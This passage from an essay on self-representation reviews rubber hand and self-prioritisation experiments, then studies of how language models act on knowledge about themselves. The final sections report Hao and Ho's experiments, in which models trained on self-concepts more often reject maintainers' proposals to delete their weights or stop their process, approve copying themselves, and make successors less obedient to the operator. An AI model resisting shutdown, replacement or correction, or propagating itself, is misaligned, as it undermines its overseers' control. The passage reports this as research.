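Later experiments found that the illusion can affect movement. Zopf, Truong and colleagues (2011), in *Viewing and feeling touch modulates hand position for reaching*, placed a rubber hand 20 centimetres to the right of each participant's right hand. After the stroking, a line appeared on a screen half a metre away, and the participant had to touch the screen below it with a single fast movement. If participants felt that their hand was further right than it really was, they should land too far to the left.

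The 14 participants' reaches landed 8.5 millimetres further left after synchronous stroking than after asynchronous stroking, about 4 per cent of the distance between the hands. Almost all participants showed the shift. Their reaches already differed in direction between the two conditions by nearly 3 degrees about 90 milliseconds after the movement began, so the illusion probably affected how they planned the reach.

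Zopf and colleagues suggest that Kammers's first study found no effect because its reaches involved both hands. That doesn't explain the video experiment, in which people also pointed with one hand at a visible target. A more important difference may be that the experimenters in the video experiment covered the image before people pointed, whereas Zopf and colleagues used a cloth that hid the real hand but not the rubber one.

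A grasping experiment in *How many motoric body representations can we grasp?* (Kammers, Kootker and colleagues, 2009) gave a different kind of result. The gap between the rubber hand's thumb and index finger was set to 4 or 6 centimetres. Eleven people watched the rubber hand while an experimenter stroked those two fingers on it and on their own hand, then closed their eyes and grasped a cylinder. They opened their own hand 7.1 millimetres wider on the way to the cylinder when the rubber hand had the larger gap. Changing the starting gap of their own hand by the same 2 centimetres made a difference of only 4.6 millimetres. They also moved more slowly when the two gaps didn't match.

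Kammers and colleagues accept that this challenges one of the reasons for distinguishing the body image from the body schema. But they used synchronous stroking on every trial, so they can't tell whether the feeling of ownership played any part. People might open their hand wider after looking at any wide-open hand.

If the reaching result holds up, bodily illusions can alter more than the body image. A defender of the distinction could say that the body schema is just less susceptible to them. But researchers don't agree on what the terms cover. The review *Body Schema plasticity of the arm* presents the rubber hand illusion as a common way to test the body schema, although Kammers and colleagues had used it to show that the schema is unaffected. Until researchers settle which responses each representation controls, they can't use the distinction to predict whether the illusion will affect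 a new task.

### How much of the illusion is suggestion

All these experiments depend on the assumption that the timing of the strokes causes the illusion. But participants may also guess what is supposed to happen, and some people can have vivid experiences because they expect to. In *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand illusion*, Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020) tested 353 people for both the illusion and hypnotisability, which is how readily someone has experiences that another person suggests. Hypnotisability accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in how strongly people reported the illusion after synchronous stroking, and about 2 per cent of the variation in drift.

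Lush and colleagues had hoped to show that expectations cause the illusion. They told one group to expect it from synchronous stroking and another to expect it from asynchronous stroking. The instructions didn't reliably change what people expected, so the only evidence left was correlational.

Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, reanalysed the same data. They found that hypnotisability accounted for as much of the variation in reports after asynchronous stroking as after synchronous stroking, and did not predict the difference between the two conditions. The least suggestible quarter of participants still reported the illusion. Lush and Seth (2022), in their *Reply to* Ehrsson and colleagues, maintain that suggestion is probably at least part of the cause.

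The disagreement is partly about whether comparing the two conditions removes the effect of suggestion. That works only if people expect the same from both, but participants given no special instructions expected more from synchronous stroking. Still, if that expectation produced the illusion through suggestibility, the most suggestible people should have shown the biggest difference between conditions, and they didn't. The evidence against such a relationship is fairly good for people's reports of the illusion but too weak to settle the matter for drift.

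In Scientific American's *Hypnosis Experts Cast Doubt on Famous Psychological Experiments*, Lush argues that judgements of hand position can also be influenced by expectation, because people who only watch a video of the experiment give the same pattern of answers. Patrick Haggard, one of the researchers on the video experiment, replies that the correlations with suggestibility are modest and leave a lot unexplained. *Reversing the rubber hand illusion with demand characteristics and phenomenological control* sets out a more direct test, in which researchers would suggest to the most suggestible tenth of people that asynchronous stroking will have the stronger effect. Even a complete reversal wouldn't show how much suggestion contributes to the illusion for everyone else.

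Suggestion is a less likely explanation of Zopf's reaches. To produce that error on purpose, participants would have to work out that they should miss to the left if their hand feels too far right, and then miss by less than a centimetre in a fast movement. Suggestion is a more serious worry for the grasping experiment, because the experimenters had asked people to pay attention to the gap between the rubber fingers.

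The size of the illusion also varies widely between experiments. The figures here are in centimetres, and positive numbers are errors consistent with feeling the real hand closer to the false one than it is.

| Experiment | Response | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kammers and colleagues, video | Reading a ruler | 5.3 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Kammers and colleagues, video | Pointing at a stick | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
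| Zopf and colleagues | Reaching for a line | 1.9 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Lush and colleagues, group without instructions | Judging position | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The effect on Zopf's reaches is larger than the effect on Lush's judgements, so a small error in reaching does not show that movement is better protected than judgement. To show that, researchers have to measure both in the same people under the same conditions, as Kammers and colleagues did.

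### Moving by sight

Ian Waterman, whom researchers call IW, has no sense of touch or limb position below the neck and moves by watching his limbs. In these experiments, people normally rely on their sense of limb position to reach accurately.

Mandrigin describes tests of patients with similar nerve damage, who can still feel pain and heat. If something hot touches one of their hands while they can't see, they can say where it touched them but can't point to the place with the other hand. If they can see the hand they are pointing with, they can show the place on a diagram. This is the reverse of numbsense, in which people can reach the place but can't report it.

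Waterman can no longer feel how far his elbow is bent. Instead he relies on seeing his forearm, which gives him its position relative to his eyes. His muscles need the same commands as before, so he has to convert that position into an elbow angle. Everyone makes a similar conversion when reaching for a cup they can see, and it adds some noise, but most people can check the result against what they feel.

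Relying on sight instead of proprioception means Waterman has to concentrate on movements that other people make without thinking. Proprioception covers the whole body at once and works in the dark, while sight covers only what he is looking at. Another person can carry a cup across a room while looking at a friend, but Waterman also has to watch the cup and his legs. If his hand moves at 30 centimetres per second and he looks away for half a second, it may be 15 centimetres from where he last saw it. He can allow for this if he remembers what movement he was making, but not if somebody bumps his arm.

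One could describe Waterman's recovery as his body image taking over from his body schema, since he moves by consciously perceiving his body. But if the body schema is whatever information a person uses to control movement, he has a new one based on sight. The two descriptions match on what he lost and what he now has to do, so they seem to differ mostly in wording.

### A circle that stands for you

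A rubber hand looks like a hand and lies where a hand could be, but a shape on a screen can come to stand for a person only because someone tells her that it does. Sui, He and Humphreys introduced a task of this kind in 2012, and *The Self-Prioritization Effect* (Desebrock and Spence, 2021) describes it. A participant learns, for example, that a circle stands for her and a square for a stranger. She then sees a shape with a word, such as a circle with "you" or a square with "you", and judges whether they match. People are usually faster and more accurate when the matching pair stands for themselves, which psychologists call the self-prioritisation effect. Since the shapes have no earlier connection with anyone, the effect can't be due to lifelong familiarity, as it could be with a person's own name or face.

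*Self-prioritization in working memory gating* reports an experiment in which 90 people took an average of 492 milliseconds to respond for "you" and 554 for "stranger", a difference of about 11 per cent. On matching pairs, they made errors 4 per cent of the time for themselves and 13 per cent for the stranger. When the shape and word didn't match, the error rates were about the same for both.

Some repetitions don't find both effects. *You do you* reports an experiment in which 32 people made fewer errors for the self but showed no significant difference in response times. Two experiments in *Self-association enhances early attentional selection through automatic prioritization of socially salient signals* each found an accuracy advantage of about one standard deviation, which is large for a psychological effect.

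The words themselves may explain a little of the advantage. Desebrock and Spence point out that concrete words produce a similar one, so "you" and "stranger" may differ in concreteness as well as in whom they refer to. They used "yours" and "theirs" in their own experiments, and note that earlier work found an effect of the self beyond that of concreteness.

### Seeing, deciding or moving

People could save those 62 milliseconds by recognising the shape sooner, choosing a response sooner or moving faster. The evidence for better perception is weak. In an experiment described in *It's not always about me*, patterns standing for the self became visible no sooner than others when a competing image in the other eye suppressed them. In another, people's eyes didn't find lines that stood for themselves any more readily. In both experiments, the same people showed the usual advantage in the matching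 task. In the two experiments with the large accuracy advantage, people processed their own shape more slowly in a separate test of attention, at least when they had to make a social decision about it.

Janczyk and colleagues looked for the source of the advantage by giving people two tasks in quick succession. People can't choose two responses at once, so the second choice has to wait for the first. Suppose the first task occupies them for 300 milliseconds. Recognising the second shape in 150 milliseconds instead of 180 then doesn't speed up their response, because they have to wait either way. Using this kind of reasoning, the researchers concluded that the advantage arises in a central stage, which includes holding things in memory and choosing a response. They found no contribution from movement, but called that finding preliminary because people only had to press a key.

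*Self-Reference in Action* (Desebrock, Sui and Spence, 2018) used a task that required more movement. Participants held down a "home" button, released it when they had decided, and reached for a target key 14 centimetres away. Reaction time ran until they released the button, and movement time ran from then until they reached the key. Participants reacted and moved faster when the pair stood for themselves, and they completed more of those movements correctly.

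The effect on movement time was very consistent. Desebrock and Spence report an effect size of 2.46, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences follow a bell-shaped curve, more than 99 per cent of people move faster for their own shape. The effect size doesn't show how many milliseconds faster they are.

The result had two other possible explanations. Since people could see their arm, they might have deliberately adjusted their reach in favour of their own shape. They were also reaching towards the screen, and people tend to move more quickly towards things they like. In their 2021 study, Desebrock and Spence hid participants' hands under a box and shortened the distance to 6 centimetres, which left little opportunity to adjust. In a second experiment, participants moved sideways, away from both the screen and their own body. Participants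 moved faster for their own shape in both experiments.

So the advantage does seem to reach the movement itself, but it may start earlier. A person who is more certain of her choice might move more vigorously. Desebrock, Sui and Spence discuss a signal in the brain that builds up as a person commits to a movement and also affects its speed. If that signal only made people let go of the button too early, they should have completed fewer movements correctly, but they completed more. The results don't rule out that the signal could be stronger because the decision was easier, in which case the difference would come from the decision and not the movement system.

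Actual belongings can affect movement differently. Desebrock and colleagues describe an experiment in which people reached for either their own mug or the experimenter's, and they reached for their own in a straighter line. Each person knew whose mug it was, so the difference may have more to do with politeness about using someone else's mug than with a faster route from a self-representation to the arm.

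The shape task also depends less on a self-representation than the rubber hand experiments do. A person needs some estimate of where her hand is to plan a reach, so an error in the estimate she uses will show up in the movement. In the matching task, she only has to remember which shape goes with which word to press the right key. Perry's amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, could learn that a circle goes with the name "Rudolf Lingens" and answer every question correctly without realising that he was Lingens, though he would probably respond no faster to the circle than to a stranger's square. The experiments can therefore show that recognising a label as one's own speeds up a response, but not that this recognition is necessary for the response.

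The circle also isn't connected to a participant's actions in the way that JP-B4's self-token is connected to JP-B4's controls. If a message on the screen said that the circle should take a sip of water, the participant would have to remember that the circle stood for her before she picked up her glass.

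## Language models that must act on what they know about themselves

The word "you" can stand for a language model much as a circle stood for people in the shape-matching task. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). When a model reads "You leave the room" in the description of a game, it has to work out what a player in that position would know, and then choose a move. It has only the text to go on, since it isn't in a room and can't see.

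### Ask, tell or pass

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a game of this kind to test whether models can act on what they and others know. The model plays as A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. Objects go in and out of a bag, a box and a basket. A player in the room knows everything that happens there, while a player outside knows only who enters or leaves. The rules include a warning that the description will leave out anything put into a container while the player is away.

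At the end of each story, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the answer, the model can ask another player about a container, tell another player about one, or pass. Asking or telling subtracts half a point, and passing subtracts nothing.

In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box while everyone is in the room, and then you leave. You will have to say what is in the box. The correct action is to ask B, who is still inside, because somebody may have moved the apple since you left. If you had stayed, the correct action would have been to pass.

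Other scenarios depend on what the teammate knows. B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. B will have to say what is in the bag, so you should tell B about the ball.

Ackerman tested 28 models from seven providers, all released since May 2024, on ten versions of each of 26 types of scenario. Ten people recruited through Slack channels about AI alignment also played. These people did well on every kind of task, which shows that the rules are clear enough to follow, though Ackerman suspects they were more attentive than most people. A player who always chose the same one of the two plausible actions would score 50 per cent.

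Some models had to act immediately, and others could first write a reasoning trace, which is text a model writes for itself. Without a trace, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. Recent models matched people at tracking a teammate's knowledge, but no model did notably better than chance at tracking its own. Claude Opus 4.6 acted correctly in 98.3 per cent of the scenarios about its teammate's knowledge and exactly 50 per cent of those about its own. GPT-5 passed in the apple scenario.

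With a trace, GPT-5 asked B. The best models were nearly perfect on all the tasks when they had a trace, and several reached human level on tasks about their own knowledge.

The newest models in the experiment came from the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 series. Companies have released newer ones since, and the near-chance scores may not hold for them. But within the experiment, later and more capable models were no better than earlier ones at acting on their own knowledge without a reasoning trace.

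### Two steps that could fail

A model that passes in the apple scenario may have gone wrong at either of two steps:

story → what the player knows → action

The model may not have inferred that its information could be out of date, or it may have inferred this but not that it should ask. Ackerman used two controls to distinguish these possibilities in some of the more capable models, which again had to respond without a reasoning trace. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses.

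| Test | Own knowledge | Teammate's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 53.2 | 89.3 |
| Same game, with each player's state listed | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Original story, with a verbal question | 61.5 | 95.0 |

The first control replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. For the apple scenario, the list would state that the box contained an apple when you left and that things can happen while you are away. The rules, actions and points stayed the same. Six of the seven models then acted correctly every time on their own knowledge, while DeepSeek V3.1 got worse. So most of these models could choose the right action when they were told what they themselves knew.

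The second control kept the story but replaced the choice of action with a yes-or-no question, such as whether you know for certain what the box currently contains. If the models' only problem had been turning a correct report into an action, they should have answered this correctly. They were right about themselves only 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.7 per cent when asked what B believed was in a container.

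Six models took both the game and the verbal test. They averaged about 54 per cent on their own knowledge in the game, 46 points short of a perfect score, and fell 38 points short in the verbal test. So most of the failure was present before they had to choose an action. The models are more like a robot that never records its leak under any name for itself than like JP-B4, which could store "I am leaking oil" and stay where it was.

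This explanation doesn't fit every model. Gemini 3 Flash answered 77.5 per cent of the verbal questions about itself correctly but scored 50 per cent in the game, so it did worse when it had to act on what it knew. The gap was larger for the seven weakest models, which averaged 73.8 per cent on the verbal questions and 39.3 per cent in the game. Listing the players' states raised their game score only to 48.9 per cent. These models described their own knowledge better than the stronger models did, but couldn't use it in the game.

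The scoring is also open to an objection. Let p be the probability that the apple is still in the box, and suppose that B answers honestly:

ask B: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points

pass: p points on average

If the apple probably hasn't been touched, passing is the better bet, even for a player who knows she might be wrong. But this can't explain the verbal scores, because the verbal question was about certainty and there was no penalty for answering it. The models also chose to ask B when the list described their state, although the list's reminder that things can happen may have made a change seem more likely.

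Neither control examined the inside of a network, so a model might still contain information about its own ignorance that affects neither its answers nor its moves. The controls show that it hadn't formed a self-representation it could use to answer or to choose moves.

### A change that nobody describes

The comparison between self and teammate is uneven because the story describes the swap that B missed but leaves out any swap that the player couldn't have seen. To recognize that the player's own belief may be out of date, the model has to notice that the story might be omitting something.

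*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) may help to explain why the teammate is easier. It found that two models solve simple false-belief problems with general mechanisms for detecting when a representation differs from the current state of the world. B's case contains such a difference, but the apple scenario, in which an apple only goes into a box, does not.

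A fairer comparison would have you and B both leave while C and D stay behind, and then ask whether B knows for certain what is in the box. If models failed at this too, their trouble would be with unseen changes, regardless of who missed them. Ackerman's teammate scores don't include this case. Unseen changes may be hard, since children develop a similar ability only after the age of five, later than the other abilities in the game.

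Models can make some decisions that depend on their own knowledge. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* reports that recent models can base decisions on how confident they are in what they know.

### What writing it down does

A model that writes a reasoning trace can state "I left, so I can't see the box" and then use that sentence as input when it chooses an action. Without a trace, it has to choose in a single pass through its network. The trace turns a story about "you" into a statement of what the player knows, similar to the list in Ackerman's first control, and most capable models can act on such a statement.

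This conversion takes time and computation. In one scenario, DeepSeek-R1 wrote nearly 1,000 words before giving the short command to ask B about the box. A long reasoning trace also gives a model more chances to go wrong. Adding irrelevant events to the stories had little effect on models that acted immediately, but models that wrote traces sometimes became confused while reasoning about them.

On the self-knowledge task, models tended to do worse if they called themselves "you" in their traces and better if they called themselves "I", up to a point. In traces with a very large number of "I"s, the model often insisted repeatedly that it knew the answer.

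DeepSeek-R1's traces for three nearly identical scenarios show what the difference may involve. In the first, it writes "when I'm outside, I can't see what's going on in the room" and correctly decides to ask. In the second, it calls itself "you" and repeats the rule that it won't hear about changes it missed, but then reasons that the brick must still be in the basket because the story doesn't mention anyone moving it. It treats the story as a complete record instead of as what one player saw. In the third, it makes the same mistake even though it uses "I" throughout.

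A model may therefore write "I" because it has already taken up the player's point of view. Some models may also favour "I" and be better at the game for unrelated reasons. Researchers could test whether the pronoun itself affects play by starting the same model's traces with "I" or "you" at random. There is little reason to expect the word alone to be enough, since JP-B4 could use English pronouns perfectly without going to the repair shop.

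A reasoning trace also doesn't help a model with every kind of fact about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that reasoning left models' descriptions of their own tendencies largely unchanged.

### Judging that a tool is needed

Assistant models can often call tools, such as a calculator or a weather service, by writing a command in a fixed format. Whether a model needs a tool depends partly on what it can do without one, so the model must act on a fact about itself when it decides whether to call one. Models often fail here at the step that most capable models managed in Ackerman's first control.

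Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, gave 18 models a set of 1,076 tasks. They first asked each model which tools a task required, without letting it do the task. Separately, they let it do the task and recorded which tools it called. They scored both responses by their overlap with the correct set of tools:

score = number of tools in both sets / number of tools in either set

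If a task requires two tools and the model calls only one of them, the model scores 0.5. If a task requires no tools, the model scores 1 for naming or calling none and 0 otherwise. The table shows average scores as percentages.

| Model | Tools required: judging | Tools required: acting | No tools required: judging | No tools required: acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 98.7 | 57.3 | 8.0 | 45.5 |
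| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 97.7 | 97.2 | 24.6 | 18.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 98.9 | 92.6 | 29.2 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 98.4 | 96.2 | 44.7 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 98.6 | 55.9 | 41.0 | 31.6 |

When tasks required tools, Qwen3-235B without reasoning judged almost perfectly which ones it needed, but often didn't call them. The gap between judging and calling was 41 points, compared with less than one point for the reasoning version. Reasoning isn't always enough, however, because DeepSeek-R1 also writes reasoning traces and had a gap of 43 points.

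The right half of the table makes Qwen's improvement less impressive. Without reasoning, it named tools for 92 per cent of the tasks that required none, so its near-perfect judgement on the other tasks partly reflects a tendency to name tools. With reasoning, it refrained from calling tools in only 18.9 per cent of the tasks that required none, down from 45.5 per cent. Reasoning made it call tools more often whether or not it needed them, which may partly explain why the gap closed. In 42 per cent of the tasks that required no tool, the reasoning version of Claude correctly judged that it needed none but called one anyway.

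A similar gap appears when the question itself is flawed. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, gave models science questions that had no valid answer. Qwen2.5-72B reported a problem 95.0 per cent of the time when asked whether a question had one, but only 10.8 per cent of the time when asked to answer the question. All the test questions were flawed, so here too a habit of saying yes would raise the first score.

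### Right information, wrong direction

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) looks for this gap inside the networks of four small models. It counts a model as needing a calculator for a sum if the model gets the sum wrong at least once in ten attempts without one, so the need depends on the particular model. By this standard, the models called a tool they didn't need, or failed to call one they did need, in 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of arithmetic problems.

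The researchers then trained two probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input. One predicted whether the model needed the tool and the other whether it would call it. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, and the cosine of the angle between the directions measures how closely they agree:

cosine = (need direction · call direction) / (length of one × length of the other)

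The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles, so that a change along one has no effect on the reading along the other. It was close to 0 at the point where the model chooses its next token. In most of the bad decisions, the first probe was right about the need and the model did the opposite. The network contained the information, but in a form that had little influence on the call.

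Cheng and colleagues also used the first probe to control the model's tool calls from outside. When the probe indicated that the model needed the tool, their program forced it to make the call, and otherwise it blocked the call. Bad decisions by Qwen3-8B on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6 to 9.4 per cent. This shows that the information is usable, though perhaps not that the model knew its own limits. In arithmetic, a probe may detect that the numbers in a sum are long, and the signal was weaker for factual questions, whose wording reveals less about how hard they are.

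An opening sentence can also get a model to act on what it knows about itself. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a probe to choose the opening of a model's reply, such as "I need to use a tool for this question", and the model continued from there. This reduced tool calls by 38 per cent and accuracy by only 1.7 per cent.

Letting models write their own reasoning first was less reliable. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1 to 47.9 per cent because it described the tool call in its reasoning, with the right content, but never wrote a command in the fixed format the tool requires.

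Putting information into words can also change a model's actions without improving them. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), probes recovered fairly accurate information about an opponent's strategy from three models playing simple games. The models would have earned more in about 95 per cent of games by choosing the best reply to that information. Writing the information into the prompt made it influence their moves more, but didn't reliably improve their scores. For the newer GPT-5.4 mini, a similar gap largely closed in games with two possible actions but reopened in games with three.

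### Reacting to its own words

A model may also carry a signal about itself that it never puts into words. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how certain models are about the next token when they continue different texts. They used entropy, which is low when a model strongly favours one token and high when it spreads its bets:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible token. With only two possible tokens, the entropy is 0.69 when they are equally likely and about 0.06 when one has a probability of 99 per cent.

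Five models wrote answers to the same 20 prompts, and each then processed all the answers. Every model was most certain when continuing its own text. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and largest in those with about 70 billion. It also depended on post-training, the later stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, OLMo-3 didn't show the effect. After the first stage of post-training, it showed the effect only for text marked as the assistant's, and after the next stage, it did so for its own text in any position.

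Part of the explanation seems to be that a model's own text rarely surprises it, because it picked each token from its own predictions. The network tracks how unlikely the latest token was, and when G. and Lindsey artificially raised this signal, the model became less certain about what came next. A model can compare each incoming token with what it expected, much as the robot Alice checked what she heard against what she was playing, and it doesn't need a name for itself to do so. But low surprise doesn't prove authorship, since a famous passage that the model has memorised is also unsurprising.

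Models can also report that someone else wrote the start of their answer, but they seem to do this differently. Llama-3.1-70B tends to settle on a topic before it writes its first word. If a prompt asks it to think of a food and the researchers begin its answer with "Haggis is", it can detect the intrusion when asked. When G. and Lindsey changed the model's stored record of the prompt to match haggis, it stopped reporting an intrusion. This worked even when they made the change after the answer was complete, and the part of the change that mattered lay outside the signals for surprise and entropy. The reaction and the report can therefore diverge, as reaching and judging did for people watching a video of their own hand.

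It isn't clear that this signal could help in Ackerman's game, because it concerns which words the model wrote, while the game depends on what a player called "you" could see from outside a room. The researchers also used older models and simple prompts, so they don't know how the signal behaves when a model's own words alternate with tool output.

Recognising one's own words is also a different skill from deliberately marking them as one's own. In the game described in *a mirror test for llms*, a model sees two unlabelled streams of words and has to work out which one it is writing. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 did this almost perfectly against most opponents, largely by recognising words it tends to choose, such as "Kaleidoscope" and "Luminescence". Its accuracy fell to chance when the other stream began by duplicating its words and then continued their theme. It could have marked its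 stream by writing its own name or spelling out a message to itself over several turns, much as Teller's robots stamp their feet, but it didn't do so consistently enough to win.

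## Language models trained on descriptions of themselves

In Ackerman's game, models worked from a story in the prompt. A model can also learn facts about itself from documents in its training data, and then has to use them without the prompt repeating them. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Taken out of context*, using models that are now long out of date.

They explain the difficulty with a story in which the actor Brad Pitt wakes up with no idea who he is. He reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take medicine every day for a serious illness, but he won't look for the medicine until he suspects that he is the man in the article. A language model could likewise know from research papers how developers test models of its kind, but not use this knowledge in a test because it hasn't connected the papers with itself.

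### Learning to be Pangolin

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with a simple behavior. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark responds to a country's name with its international calling code, and Quokka replies to everything with the same sentence. The team trained GPT-3 on descriptions of all seven, without any examples of their replies. They then gave the model a prompt such as "Pangolin is given the input 'What's the weather like?'" and checked whether it continued in German. The prompt didn't mention German, and the model answered without writing any reasoning first.

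Training on 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot had almost no effect. The model behaved correctly at most 6 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent before training, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the scoring. Trained instead on 300 different wordings of each sentence, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", it behaved correctly 17 per cent of the time. Adding 50 worked examples for each of three other chatbots raised the average to 37 per cent, but results varied widely between habits. After this training, GPT-3 gave Quokka's sentence every time and the right calling code 60 per cent of the time, but almost never answered in German.

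Remembering the descriptions was much easier than acting on them. Even the smallest models could state a chatbot's habit when asked a question they hadn't seen in training. Berglund and colleagues don't know why rewording helps with acting, but it may be related to their finding that a model trained on a sentence of the form "A is B" doesn't become more likely to complete "B is" with "A". In Molyneux and Teller's design, an agent can follow a single link between two files in either direction, but a model trained on text may need to read both "A is B" and "B is A".

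A harder test referred to Pangolin only as "Latent's AI assistant". To respond correctly, the model had to combine documents saying that a company called Latent had released Pangolin with others saying that Pangolin answers in German. The best model responded correctly 9 per cent of the time.

Neither test requires the model to conclude that it is Pangolin, which is the kind of step Pitt was missing. The prompt tells the model whose reply to write, so it can play Pangolin as any actor could after reading the same descriptions. The experiments measure how hard it is to get from a description to a behaviour, which is only part of what Pitt has to do.

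Descriptions with little effect of their own can still matter later. In a further experiment, a smaller model wrote film reviews as Pangolin and received a reward for each:

reward = how positive the review is (0 to 1) + 10 if it is in German

After 500 rounds of training, a model that had earlier been trained on a set of documents including some about Pangolin wrote in German 88 per cent of the time. A model trained on the same set without the Pangolin documents never found the bonus.

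### Five meanings of "I"

JP-B4 has one body, so it is clear what its self-token should stand for, but when a language model writes "I", the word could stand for several things. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) considers five: the file of weights, the running instance, the whole family of models, the goal the model is pursuing, and its stable preferences. One of these can be destroyed while others remain. For example, deleting every copy of a model's weights may leave the family and the goal intact.

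For each meaning, Hao and Ho prepared 1,200 short dialogues in which a user asks about identity and the model answers. The answers follow a definition of what counts as the same self, what changes that self survives, and when it ends. In the version about weights, for instance, anything with exactly those weights is "you", and you end when no copy exists. Another model checked that no dialogue stated or implied a preference, an intention, an action or a value judgement. Hao and Ho then trained five recent open-weight models on each set, which gave 25 variants.

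In the main test, a maintainer proposes to permanently end one feature of the model's deployment while keeping everything else the same, including the system's performance. The model approves or rejects the proposal. The table shows how much more often, on average over the five models, variants rejected the proposal that would end what they had learned to call "I".

| What "I" means | Proposal | Change in rejections (percentage points) |
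|---|---|---|
| Weights | Replace the weights and delete every copy of the old ones | +45 |
| Running instance | Stop the process and let a new one with the same weights take over | +52 |
| Model family | Delete all other versions and develop no new ones | +27 |
| Goal | Replace the goal with another | +8 |
| Preferences | Replace the preferences with others | +24 |

The training didn't make models more resistant to change in general. Rejection rates fell in 14 of the 20 cases where the proposal was about something other than the variant's own "I". Models that had learned to identify with their family rejected the other four proposals 17 to 35 points less often than before. In a second test, models were asked what to carry over into a new deployment that had room for only three of five features. Variants put their own "I", or the nearest available substitute, first more often by 74, 45, 55,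 46 and 4 points, in the order of the table.

Explaining why François ducked required a belief about who was in danger and a desire that he not be shot. Training gave these models only the belief. The beliefs "I am these weights" and "someone will delete these weights" lead a model to refuse only if it already treats its own ending as something to avoid. Hao and Ho write that self-propagation can arise "with no goal at all". Their filter shows that the dialogues taught no such goal, but the models may have acquired one earlier, perhaps from all the human writing about people who don't want to die. If so, the experiment shows that a new belief about what "I" refers to can redirect a tendency the model already had.

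These results come from models choosing between labelled options in written scenarios. No model had access to its own weights or could have prevented anyone from deleting them. Hao and Ho trained each variant only once, so they can't tell how much the figures would vary between training runs.

### An identical copy

Copies of a language model can share everything except the running process, whereas another robot, even one that looks just like JP-B4, is somewhere else and has its own wiring. Hao and Ho told each variant about a deployment identical to its own and asked whether that deployment was itself. They also asked whether it would accept being shut down and replaced, either by an identical deployment or by an unrelated one, and whether it would approve making a copy of itself that did not help with the task. The figures are percentages of responses.

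| What "I" means | "The copy is me" | Accepts replacement by a copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Approves copying itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
| Model family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 |
| Running instance | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

The answers in the first column nearly repeat the training material, which states that anything with the same weights, goal or preferences is "you". The figure for the family is lower mainly because those models tended to answer that both deployments were parts of one self, which Hao and Ho counted as a no.

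The models' decisions about replacement go beyond the dialogues, which contain no decisions. Models that had objected to the deletion of their weights mostly accepted it when a copy of those weights would keep running elsewhere. Models that identified with the running instance objected with or without a copy, since the instance would end either way.

Part of the rise in approval of copying has nothing to do with which deployment the model considers its own. After training, models approved copying an unrelated deployment in 13 to 29 per cent of responses, which they had never done before. But the margin in favour of their own deployment also grew, from 15 percentage points to between 20 and 27, except among models that identified with the running instance, where it fell to 11.

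If two copies of a model both use "I" to mean their shared weights, "I will take the left door" doesn't specify which copy goes left. To divide up work, they need another token that distinguishes them, such as the identity numbers that engineers give to agents with a shared network.

Hao and Ho also let the models configure a successor. Untrained models made it follow the operator in 96 per cent of responses. Models trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences did so in 41 to 46 per cent, and trained it as their own continuation about as often. In another version of the task, the trained models nearly always gave the successor the features they identified with. This is weak evidence that the training had an effect, because the untrained models already passed on their own preferences in 98 per cent of responses.

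### Reactions to a late bus

Training text can change what a model does without describing the model. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each set of about 343 reactions expressed one belief: that the speaker is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The reactions rarely named the belief.

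The researchers then gave ten models other kinds of situations, asking, for example, what they would do next or why something had happened. Each situation had six possible replies, one for each belief, and the researchers counted the reply with the highest average probability per token as the model's choice. Before training, a model chose the reply for a given belief one time in six on average. After training on a belief, it chose the matching reply 14 to 24 percentage points more often.

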